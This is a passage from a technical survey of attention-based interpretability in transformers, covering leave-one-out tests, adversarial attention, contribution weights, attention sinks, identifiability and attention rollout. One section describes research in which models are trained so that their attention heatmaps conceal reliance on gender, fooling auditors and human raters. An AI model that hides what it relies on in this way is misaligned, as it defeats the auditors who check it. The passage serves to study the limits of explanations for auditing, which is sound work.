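| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | – |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| Weighted total | | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.14 |

Sentence A has the highest attention weight, but removing it makes the review look more positive. Removing sentence B alone reverses the decision. The gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight correctly ranks B first. In this simple case, that gradient is just the sentence's score.

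In recurrent models that attend to whole sentences at the last step, removing the sentence with the largest weight left the decision unchanged for about 91% of Yahoo Answers questions and 86% of IMDb reviews, with Amazon and Yelp reviews in between. This is partly because the texts contain redundant information. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences. Serrano and Smith still found the result surprising because most of these texts have ten sentences or fewer.

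The attention weights carried some information. Removing the sentence with the highest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one, and in the exceptions the two sentences tended to have similar weights. But attention was a poor guide to what would change the decision. When the researchers removed items from the top of a ranking downwards until the decision flipped, ranking by gradients usually required fewer removals than ranking by attention. In all 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking required fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In some models that attended to individual words, the decision didn't flip until most of a text of several hundred words had been removed.

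In models without an encoder, where each vector represents only its own word, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This agrees with the results for averaging encoders. It also suggests that attention may be worse at identifying the words behind a prediction in transformers, because every layer mixes information between positions.

### The reply and its four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. They argued that training had fitted the attention layer and the rest of the classifier to each other, whereas the search changed the attention weights independently. The search was also bound to succeed, because a typical film review has 179 weights that only have to combine into one number. Since the search could choose new weights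 for every text, nobody had shown that a single trained model could produce such weights across a whole dataset. Even if one could, this would show only that another explanation exists, which is compatible with attention also being an explanation.

Their first test replaced the learned attention with equal weights for all words. This reduced the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on business and world news. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the classifier finds. They argued that if a classifier works equally well without learned attention, scrambling the weights will change little, and that this result is not evidence about tasks where attention matters. They dropped both news datasets from the later tests.

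They next trained the same classifier eight times from different random starting points to see how much this alone changed the attention weights. The weights were fairly stable for short film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so the divergent weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those patients are less impressive.

The third test was a fairer search for alternatives. Instead of choosing weights text by text, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model $a$ to imitate the predictions of the original model $b$ while attending differently. For each text, the training minimised

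$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the two predictions, the second is the difference between the two sets of attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. On diabetes, one such model matched the original F1 score of 0.775 with substantially different attention. The average distance between the two sets of weights was 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. Pushing the distance to 0.65 reduced the F1 score to 0.69. The single-text search had therefore overstated how much the weights could change, although its basic claim still held.

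In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights mark informative words. They built a simple model that processes each word without access to its neighbours, and imposed weights on it from outside. If the imposed weights mark informative words, the model should do well. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb film reviews |
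|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarially trained model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model more than weights it learned for itself, so they are not arbitrary. The adversarial weights did badly on three tasks but matched the originals on anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the anaemia result to the dataset, in which most cases are positive and a handful of words identify them. The adversary could not move as far from the original weights there, so its weights stayed useful.

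The diabetes result is weaker than it looks because the adversary that supplied the weights had itself lost accuracy, with an F1 score of 0.69. Its weights may have worked poorly in the simple model partly because the adversary was a worse model. The IMDb result does not have this problem, because that adversary still scored 0.905 while its weights lowered the simple model's score to 0.700.

This test shows that the original weights mark words that are useful to a model that processes each word separately, but it does not establish that the recurrent model relied on those words. The recurrent model could succeed with a large weight on "was" if the vector at that position contained enough information from the rest of the review. The same weight would be useless to a model whose vector at that position contained information only about the word "was".

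Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, used most of the same datasets to measure how much information the vectors with the largest attention weights contained about the output. With a bidirectional LSTM and the additive attention that Bahdanau and colleagues had used for translation, vectors with larger weights were consistently more informative. Weights from scaled dot-product attention, which transformers use, matched this information less closely, and the ranking was unreliable where weights were nearly equal. These results support using attention weights to identify which vectors matter, but they don't show that the weights identify which words matter.

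### Models that hide what they use

An auditor has a different worry, which is that somebody may have trained a model to produce misleading weights. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how easy this is. They chose a set of words that a model was not supposed to attend to and added a penalty to its training:

$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - A)$$

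where $A$ is the total attention on the forbidden words. The penalty is zero when $A$ is zero and grows without limit as $A$ approaches 1. It does nothing to stop the model from using the words.

In one task, the model had to tell from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers selected the data so that gender was a strong clue, with few women among the surgeons and few men among the other physicians. An ordinary recurrent model was right 96.4% of the time and put half its attention on words such as "she" and "Mr". When the researchers removed those words from the data, accuracy dropped to 93.3%. With the penalty on attention to gender words, less than 0.01% of the attention fell on them, and accuracy was 96.7%. The model was still using gender, but a heatmap of its attention would not have shown this.

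The recurrent models did this by moving information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. In a related task that depended entirely on pronouns, the researchers set all attention to the pronouns to zero after training, and the model was still right more than 99% of the time. A simpler model that could not move information between words instead made the forbidden words' vectors much longer, so that a tiny weight multiplied by a large vector still had an effect.

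They also tested BERT by attaching an unrelated Wikipedia sentence to each film review, then trained it to classify the review while penalising attention to the review. BERT needed the review to do better than chance. They blocked attention between the two sentences, so information from both could combine only in the special token that BERT uses for classification. The largest share of that token's attention that any head gave to the review fell from 96.2% to less than 0.001%, but accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 90.2%.

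These experiments show that attention weights can conceal what a model uses. Because the penalty was designed to produce this concealment, the experiments don't show that ordinary training does so. But anyone who relies on attention to certify that a model ignores gender would need to know how the model was trained.

### Whether highlights look right to people

Pruthi and colleagues then showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. All the models used gender and were about 96% accurate. The students said yes to 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalised model's. They also rated how well the highlights captured the real factors on a four-point scale, giving the penalised model 2.67, close to the ordinary model's 3.00. An adversarial model of the kind that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained scored only 1.00,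 because the students noticed that it tended to put all its attention on one irrelevant word. Three students are a small sample, though they agreed almost perfectly.

A larger study, *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol* (Bhan, Achache and colleagues, 2023), gave more favourable results for attention, but on the different question of whether highlighting words helps people classify texts. In the study, 100 employees of a consulting firm classified film texts with some words highlighted. The highlights came from the last attention layer of DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), from LIME or SHAP (two methods that estimate influence by changing the input), or from a random generator. When people judged whether reviews were positive, they took 10.5 seconds with attention highlights, 10.8 with LIME, 10.7 with SHAP and 11.2 with random ones.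 Accuracy was between 95% and 96% with all four. Attention also gave the fastest answers for telling action films from dramas, but people were slightly faster with random highlights for horror and comedy.

This study tested whether the highlights were plausible, not whether they were faithful, and it used only texts that the model had classified correctly. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) found no detectable relation between faithfulness and agreement with human explanations in three language models, but with about 400 examples per model, the test could have missed a weak relation.

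### What the mathematics shows for one layer

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out exactly how attention relates to other explanations in a small self-attention classifier with one layer. If it has one head, its output can be written as

$$f = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(w \cdot v_t)$$

where $v_t$ is the value vector of word $t$ and $w$ is the final layer of the classifier. They proved that the gradient for each word is proportional to $\alpha_t$, which helps explain why attention and gradients sometimes agree. But the gradient also depends on how the word's content affects the output and on how a change to the word would redirect the attention, and the weight alone includes neither.

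LIME replaces random sets of words with a blank token many times and fits a linear formula to the resulting outputs. For long texts with no repeated words, its score for word $t$ comes out at roughly

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\big(\alpha_t\,(w \cdot v_t) - \alpha'_t\,(w \cdot v'_t)\big)$$

where the primes mark the blank token in the same position. Suppose that two words each have an attention weight of 0.3, that $w \cdot v_t$ is 2 for one and −2 for the other, and that the blank contributes nothing. LIME gives them 0.9 and −0.9, while attention gives them the same positive score although they push the prediction in opposite directions.

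Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME reveal more than attention. They prove their results for a single layer without residual connections or feed-forward steps, and do not claim that the formulas apply to a full transformer. They also describe work by Neely and colleagues, who found that explanation methods often disagree and argued that agreement should not be used as a test unless the right answer is known. This objection weakens the evidence from the 2019 correlation experiments, which show that attention and gradients differ but not which is wrong.

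### Tests on recent language models

Basu and Chakraborty ran a direct test on seven language models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They averaged the attention weights over all layers and heads, kept the 20% of tokens with the largest averages, removed the rest, and measured how much of the prediction remained:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{no text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{no text})}$$

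Here $s$ is the model's score for its original answer. In the paper's example, a model scores "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" 0.78 for positive, "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone 0.72, and no text 0.50. The two words therefore preserve 0.22 of the 0.28 gain over no text, or 79%.

That number is hard to interpret on its own, because random words might do as well. They therefore compared each selection with 50 random selections of the same size. A selection's win rate is the share of random selections it beats, so chance would produce 50%.

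With the other words deleted, attention's win rates ranged from 44% to 95% across 28 combinations of model and task. The rate was above 60%, the study's threshold for calling an explanation faithful, in 16 combinations and below 50% in four. Simple gradients did worse, falling below 50% in 14 combinations, often because they gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. This reverses the usual result from 2019, when gradients looked like the better guide. Different tests may partly explain the reversal, since Serrano and Smith took gradients with respect to the attention weights and removed the top items instead of keeping them.

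The results also depend on how one removes words. Deleting most of a sentence leaves a fragment unlike the model's usual input, so Basu and Chakraborty also tried replacing the unwanted words with words from other texts. In the inference task below, the model must classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Model and task | Explanation | Win rate, deleting words (%) | Win rate, replacing words (%) |
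|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, inference | Attention | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2, inference | Gradient | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.2, IMDb reviews | Attention | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, inference | Attention | 77.3 | 77.5 |

For Llama on the inference task, attention explains predictions either very well or worse than chance, depending on a choice that earlier studies treated as minor. The wording of the prompt also affects the result. On short film reviews, attention's win rate in GPT-2 was 73% with one prompt and 43% with another.

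In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) studied function words and punctuation, such as "of", "the" and commas, which seem to help models keep track of a sentence. Inserting commas between neighbouring content words, where a clause might end, made later predictions more accurate. To test whether such tokens help because of the attention they receive, the researchers changed the attention weights while the model was running. They added a constant to the tokens' attention scores in every head, which raised the attention the tokens received by 16–24%. This should have improved predictions if attention were the reason the tokens helped. It had no effect on GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models, possibly harmed the larger one, and had mixed effects that roughly cancelled out in a fourth model. The researchers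 conclude that these tokens matter because of what the model computes at their positions.

But the intervention was small. The average weight on one of these tokens rose from about 0.011 to between 0.013 and 0.014. The researchers confirmed this increase only at a distance of five tokens, but looked for its effects at 40 to 90. The largest model had three billion parameters.

Averaging over all heads may also hide useful information. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that attention-based explanations had been accurate for some language models but highly inaccurate for others, and proposes treating heads differently according to their roles. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) trained a small network on the attention weights of individual heads in Llama 3.1. The network predicted the effect of deleting reasoning tokens with a correlation of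 0.88.

### What each side established

The critics established that a heatmap does not show that a prediction depended on the highlighted words. A model can give the same output with quite different attention weights, removing the most heavily weighted item often does not change the output, and a model can use a word while giving it almost no attention. Auditors therefore cannot treat low attention to gender or other forbidden information as evidence that a model does not use it.

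The defenders established that learned weights contain information about which words or vectors matter, and that critics can't dismiss them by inventing alternative weights the model would never produce. They did not show that any particular heatmap is faithful, and Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves warned against treating attention as the one true account of a prediction. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) reviewed the later literature in *Is Attention Explanation?* and, according to Lopardo and colleagues, argued that whether attention explains a prediction depends heavily on the task, with grammar among the better cases.

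For transformers, the evidence supports using attention to decide which words to test. If an attention map highlights "insulin", a researcher can remove the word, together with others that give the same information, and see whether the prediction changes. The researcher should try more than one way of removing the words and compare the results with those from removing random words. Words with low attention weights may also matter, so some of those should be tested too.

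## Why can a word receive much attention and contribute little?

A large attention weight on a very short value vector adds almost nothing to a head's output. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions also cancel each other, even though an attention heatmap would show both tokens as important. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) accounts for both effects in one measure of how much each token contributes to the output.

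### Contribution weights

Let $\tilde{v}_j = h_j W_V W_O$ be the projected value vector of token $j$. This is the vector that the head would add to the residual stream if it gave all its attention to that token. The head's actual output is the weighted sum

$$o = \sum_j \alpha_j \tilde{v}_j$$

To find token $j$'s share, take the dot product of its term with the whole output and divide by the output's squared length:

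$$c_j = \frac{(\alpha_j \tilde{v}_j)\cdot o}{\|o\|^2}$$

The shares add up to 1, because the terms add up to $o$ and the dot product of $o$ with itself is $\|o\|^2$. A dot product equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so the formula splits into three factors:

$$c_j = \alpha_j \times \frac{\|\tilde{v}_j\|}{\|o\|} \times \cos(\tilde{v}_j, o)$$

A token's contribution to the output depends on its attention weight, the length of its projected value vector relative to the output's length, and that vector's alignment with the output. Alignment is 1 when the two point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A token with a negative contribution offsets part of what the other tokens contribute.

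| Token | Attention weight | Projected value vector | Weight × value | Relative length | Alignment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | (−0.1, 0) | (−0.08, 0) | 0.26 | −0.97 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.15 | (3, 0) | (0.45, 0) | 7.83 | 0.97 | 1.13 |
| C | 0.05 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.10) | 5.22 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

The output here is (0.37, 0.10). Token A gets 80% of the attention but reduces the output. Token B gets 15%, and its contribution is larger than the final output, which offsets A's reduction.

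Earlier measures used part of this information. Cunningham and Cirone describe a measure by Kobayashi and colleagues that multiplies the attention weight by the length of the projected value vector. In the example, it gives 0.08 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.10 for C. It correctly ranks B first, but it rates A and C about equally and cannot show that A's contribution opposes those of the other two. Ferrando and colleagues instead measured the distance between each projected value vector and the output. This distance partly reflects direction, but it has no sign, and the distances do not add up to the output.

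Contribution weights can also understate a token's importance. Token C supplies the entire second entry of the output, yet its contribution is only 0.07 because the output points mostly along the first entry. If a neuron in a later layer responds only to the second entry, C is the only token that affects it.

The same formula works for a whole layer if $o$ is the sum of all the heads' outputs, so a head with a tiny output has little effect on the result. Cunningham and Cirone used this version to test how well simpler quantities predict a token's contribution in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the share of the variation in contributions that each quantity explains.

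| Predictor | First token in the text | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Attention weight × relative length | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Attention weight × alignment | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Relative length × alignment | 0.73 | 0.02 |

Attention weights explain a little under half of the variation in how much ordinary tokens contribute, and adding alignment improves the explanation more than adding length does. The weight explains almost none of the variation in the first token's contribution.

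### Removing tokens from four models

Cunningham and Cirone then tested whether tokens with large contributions matter to the model's predictions. They used Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B on school mathematics problems and educational web pages, with at most 512 tokens per text. In every layer and head, they scored each token by its average contribution to its own position and all later ones. They set the projected value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. They also ran the test with the lowest-scoring tokens. If the scores identify the tokens that matter, perplexity should rise quickly when the highest-scoring tokens are removed and only slightly when the lowest-scoring ones are.

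On the mathematics problems, contribution weights gave the best ranking in all four models at every removal rate, and raw attention weights gave the worst. Multiplying attention by length improved the ranking, and including direction improved it most. The methods came in much the same order on web text, although the curves for DeepSeek-7B differed at first. On question-answering benchmarks, Llama kept its normal accuracy at higher removal rates when tokens were dropped according to their contribution weights.

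This kind of removal deletes only the content that heads would have read from the word's position. The position keeps its residual vector and still receives attention. The tests are therefore good evidence that contribution weights rank value vectors better than attention weights do. They do not show that contribution weights rank the words of the text equally well, because a value vector in a late layer may contain information from many words.

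The main tests also exempted attention sinks, which are the most extreme case of high attention and low contribution.

### Attention sinks

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and defines a sink as a token that receives much attention but carries little information. In language models such as Llama, the sink is usually the first token, which is often a marker for the start of the text. Punctuation can also become a sink, as can the marker that separates sentences in BERT. The review cites a finding that the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of a model's heads.

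Cunningham and Cirone found that in a Llama model with one billion parameters, the first token received 63% of the attention on average and supplied 24% of the output. They report 71% and 14% for Llama-3.1-8B, but they give the same figures for a three-billion-parameter model, so one of the two pairs may be a copying error.

The most common explanation is that attention sinks let a head leave the residual stream almost unchanged. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when no token is relevant, the head can put its attention on one whose value vector is close to zero.

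Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, turned this into a measurable prediction. Suppose that the sink receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, that the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, and that the longest value vector has length $V_{\max}$. They prove that the length of the sink's value vector satisfies

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

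A head that attends almost entirely to one token can be inactive only if that token's value vector is short. For example, if the sink receives 95% of the attention, the longest value vector has length 2, and the head's output has length at most 0.1, then the sink's value vector can have length at most 0.21.

Better evidence comes from heads that shift their attention away from the sink when there is text to copy. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) examines induction heads, which copy from repeated text. On ordinary text, three of these heads in GPT-2 gave the first token 79–97% of their attention. Li then gave the model a random sequence followed by an exact repeat. During the first copy, the induction heads still attended to the first token, but during the repeat they gave 84–93% of their attention to the tokens they should copy. These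 heads appear to attend to the first token when there is nothing to copy.

### Sinks that broadcast

A sink could also broadcast information, with many positions attending to one token because its value vector holds something useful to all of them. The attention map would look the same, with one bright column, but the sink's value vector would have an ordinary length, and every position would receive roughly the same update.

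Fesser and colleagues trained small networks on tasks that require each behaviour. When a head had to output nothing for some tokens and copy the others, it learned a sink with a value vector near zero. A network that had to add information from one token to all the rest learned a sink with a value vector of normal length. They looked for both kinds in DINOv2, a vision transformer whose tokens are small patches of an image. Many sinks in its early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens, while sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length. To check that these differences matter, they altered the sinks and measured the change in the model's final representations.

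| Change to the sink | Effect for sinks with short value vectors | Effect for sinks with normal value vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Set its value vector to zero | Small | Large |
| Use the sink's value vector from another image | Small | Fairly small |
| Use an ordinary token's value vector | Large | Large |
| Block attention to it | Large | Large |

As the do-nothing account predicts, when a sink has a short value vector, its content is dispensable but the head still needs somewhere harmless to attend. Broadcast sinks do contribute something, but most of what they send seems to be a constant rather than information about the image, since a value vector from another image works almost as well. In these experiments, gated attention, which lets a head switch off its output directly, removed the do-nothing sinks and made broadcast sinks more common.

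These results come from vision models, in which every token can attend to every other. In a language model that predicts the next token, the first token can attend only to itself. If it is always the same start-of-text marker, its vectors are identical for every text, so it can supply only a constant and no information about the text that follows. Sinks at later positions, such as full stops, could carry information about the text before them.

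### Very large activations

Another account concerns how sinks arise rather than how they help attention heads. In many language models, a few entries in the residual vectors of a few tokens grow to hundreds or thousands of times the usual size. These entries, called massive activations, mostly occur at the same tokens as sinks.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how this happens. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the feed-forward step of layer 7 writes the huge values into the residual stream. They stay there because later layers only add to the stream, and the feed-forward steps of layers 35 and 36 cancel them by adding similar values with the opposite sign.

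The link to attention is the normalisation step that precedes each attention step. In its common form it rescales a vector with $d$ entries to

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

Normalising the four-entry vector (1000, 2, −1, 3) gives about (2, 0.004, −0.002, 0.006). The vector (1000, −1, 4, 0) gives almost the same result, because the first entry is so much larger than the rest. A token with this huge entry therefore has nearly the same key in every text, and heads can learn queries that match it.

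The timing of sinks and an intervention experiment both support this account. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that sinks appear in the layer right after the one that creates the massive activations. When Li clamped three of the affected entries in Llama-3-8B, the sink disappeared. GPT-2 and Pythia, which use an older form of normalisation, produce their sinks differently.

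But models can also learn sinks without massive activations. Sun and colleagues changed the normalisation and got models with sinks and no massive activations, and they report that either one can be suppressed without making the model worse at predicting text. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, go further and argue that during training the sinks lead to the massive activations. Their argument starts from the gradient that training sends back to the value vector of token $s$:

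$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge s} \alpha_{ts}\, g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for position $t$, and $\alpha_{ts}$ is the weight that position $t$ gives to token $s$. If a thousand later positions each give the first token a weight of 0.7, their weighted gradients are summed there. In the models Chen and colleagues examined, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. RMSNorm passes back smaller gradients for longer vectors, so a huge activation at the first token reduces the gradient that reaches earlier layers.

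To test the idea, they trained a model with 0.3 billion parameters, changing only the gradients on the value vectors and keeping the formula for computing outputs the same. Massive activations largely disappeared, but the sinks remained. This is compatible with Li's result, which concerns a finished model. Llama-3-8B's heads had learned to find the first token by its huge entries, so they could no longer find it without them. A model that never develops such entries can learn to find the token in another way.

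Massive activations may also supply a constant that a model's attention steps otherwise lack. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment that suggests this, in which models with explicit adjustable constants in those steps did not form massive activations.

### Sinks that suppress

Cunningham and Cirone argue that the first token both absorbs spare attention and offsets some of the effect of attention to irrelevant tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the value vectors of other tokens have an average alignment of about +0.2 with one another, so many small weights on irrelevant tokens would add up to a push in their shared direction. The first token's value vectors are short but tend to point away from those of other tokens, with an average alignment of about −0.2, so they cancel part of that push.

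A one-dimensional example shows how this works. Let the sink have the value −0.5 and let the other tokens average 1. If the sink gets a share $\alpha$ of the attention, the head's output is

$$-0.5\,\alpha + 1\,(1-\alpha) = 1 - 1.5\,\alpha$$

The output is zero when the sink gets two thirds of the attention, and −0.5 when it gets all of it. If heads had short outputs only because the sink's value is small, their outputs would be shortest at a sink weight of 1. In Llama, Cunningham and Cirone found that outputs were shortest at weights well below 1, as cancellation predicts.

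They also shrank the first token's value vectors towards zero in layers 2 to 30. Perplexity rose steadily, though it should hardly have changed if those vectors did nothing. In another test, they allowed the removal procedure to remove sinks. When they ranked tokens by attention, the sinks were removed first and the models collapsed at once, so a low contribution does not make a token safe to remove.

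This is good evidence against the simplest do-nothing account, in which setting the sink's value vector to zero would make no difference. It is weaker evidence for suppression, because zeroing the vector would also do harm if the sink broadcast a useful constant. The opposing direction and the position of the minimum favour suppression. A head that cancels stray contributions this way is still using the sink to do nothing. In the vision experiments, setting short value vectors to zero had little effect, so the balance between these mechanisms may differ between types of model.

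### Different weights, same output

Even when the value vectors are known exactly, attention weights can be hard to interpret because different weights can produce the same output. Suppose that three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. The attention weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) give an output of 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and the weights (0, 1, 0) also give 2. Heatmaps of these weights would highlight entirely different tokens, although the rest of the model receives the same number.

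Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, showed that this is normal for long texts. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output and the value vectors determine them uniquely. Stack the projected value vectors of $n$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $T$, so that a row of weights $a$ produces the output $aT$. A change $\tilde{a}$ leaves the output alone if

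$$\tilde{a}\,T = 0$$

The changes that satisfy this form the null space of $T$. The new weights must also add up to 1, so the entries of $\tilde{a}$ must add up to 0. The projected value vectors span at most $d_v$ dimensions, the size of the head, so these conditions give at most $d_v + 1$ independent equations for $n$ unknowns. That leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent ways to change the weights. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough change in any of these directions keeps them positive.

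In the example, $n$ is 3 and $d_v$ is 1, which leaves one direction, (1, −2, 1). Subtracting half of it from (0.5, 0, 0.5) gives (0, 1, 0). For a head with 64 dimensions and a text of 512 tokens, there are at least 447 such directions.

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that lies in the null space and called the remainder effective attention. In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). In BERT, effective attention is identical to ordinary attention for texts shorter than 64 tokens and becomes less similar as texts get longer. Effective attention also lacks the peak that BERT's middle layers ordinarily show at the marker between sentences, which fits the view that attention to this marker has no effect.

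Effective attention is hard to read as a set of shares because its entries need not add up to 1 and some can be negative. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) offers a version whose entries do add up to 1, but they can still be negative, despite the paper's claim to prove otherwise. For example, with the values 1, 2 and 3 and the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the method gives about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15).

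A more serious reply to the null-space argument is that a head cannot produce every set of weights, as Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*. A head's scores are dot products of queries and keys, so the matrix of scores for a whole text can have a rank no higher than the number of entries in a key. The rank is the largest number of rows of which none is a combination of the others. An alternative set of weights matters only if some score matrix of that limited rank would produce it.

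Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a small classifier on film reviews. For each review of 66 to 128 tokens, they built 1,000 random alternative sets of attention weights that left the head's output unchanged. The head could not have produced any of them, because each required scores with a rank above its limit of 64. This weakens the original argument considerably, but random alternatives are a poor sample of all possible ones, and the researchers conclude that different weights can still produce the same output. They recommend smaller keys, which restrict the alternatives further. Cutting the keys from 64 entries to one raised accuracy on the film reviews from 80.3% to 88.4%, though the task is simple and larger models may need the longer keys.

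Even when attention weights are non-identifiable, the particular weights the model used helped produce its output. But a different heatmap would not necessarily have changed the output, as the 2019 experiments with adversarial attention weights had already suggested.

### What a late position contains

Brunner and colleagues also measured how much of the original word remains at each position in BERT as the layers mix in information from other words. For each position $j$ in a layer, they calculated how strongly its vector $h_j$ responds to small changes in each input embedding $x_i$, and turned the results into shares:

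$$s_{ij} = \frac{\|\partial h_j / \partial x_i\|}{\sum_k \|\partial h_j / \partial x_k\|}$$

On 408 short texts, a position's own word contributed a median of 30.6% of the information at that position after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, another word contributed more than the original one at 30% of positions. Most of the added information came from nearby words.

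Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the last layer's vectors back to the input embeddings, and could still match 93% of positions to the right word in the sentence. The two results are compatible, since a vector can keep enough information to identify "metformin" while depending mostly on the surrounding sentence. Recovering the word with a probe therefore does not justify reading attention to that position as attention to the word, because a later head might be taking the dose or the patient's age from the same vector. Tracing information back to the original words requires combining the layers, as attention rollout attempts to do.

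Attention maps also leave out the residual path, which carries each position's existing vector forward regardless of attention. If every head at "metformin" puts all its attention on a token at the start of the text that adds almost nothing, the maps show only that attention, while the vector at "metformin" passes through the layer nearly unchanged. If the existing vector has a length of 10 and the heads together add a vector of length 0.4, a token that contributes the entire addition still changes the position's vector very little.

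Li measured the effect of the residual path in GPT-2. He averaged the attention weights over the heads in each layer and multiplied the resulting matrices across all 12 layers. The product was a distance of only about 0.0005 from a matrix in which every position attends only to the first token. When he gave the residual path equal weight with attention in each layer, the distance was 0.41. Judged by attention weights alone, the model would seem to lose nearly all differences between positions, but the residual path preserves them.

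The maps also leave out feed-forward layers. If one of these layers adds information about diabetes at "metformin", and a later head copies that information to another position, the map shows only that the head attended to "metformin".

Massive activations are another example. Sun and colleagues found that, for the affected entries, the feed-forward step responsible in Llama 2 7B computes approximately

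$$\lambda\,(s \cdot \tilde{h})^2$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the normalised vector at a position, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda$ is a very large number. Doubling the match between the vector and $s$ makes the result four times as large, so the few tokens that align closely with $s$ get enormous values and the rest do not. The step involves no attention weights. By the time the sink shows up as a bright column in the next layer's attention maps, the computation that created it is over.

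## Can attention weights be turned into a reliable measure of influence?

Measuring one word's influence means following its information through all the layers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to do this using only the attention weights.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Attention rollout starts by averaging the heads in each layer $\ell$ into one matrix of weights, $W_\ell$. It then gives half the total weight to the residual path and multiplies the layers together:

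$$A_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the part of each position's vector that carries over from the previous layer. The entry $R_{ij}$ estimates how much of the final vector at position $i$ came from input word $j$.

Here is an invented example with two layers. The weights already include the residual half.

| Position being updated | From "patient" | From "metformin" | From "for" |
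|---|---|---|---|
| "patient", layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "metformin", layer 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| "for", layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "for", layer 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In layer 2, the vector at "for" takes 0.4 from the position of "metformin", 0.6 from its own position and nothing from the position of "patient". But in layer 1, 0.3 of the vector at "metformin" and 0.1 of the vector at "for" came from "patient". Rollout multiplies the shares along each route and adds the results, which gives "patient" 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18. The same calculation gives "metformin" 0.34 and "for" 0.48.

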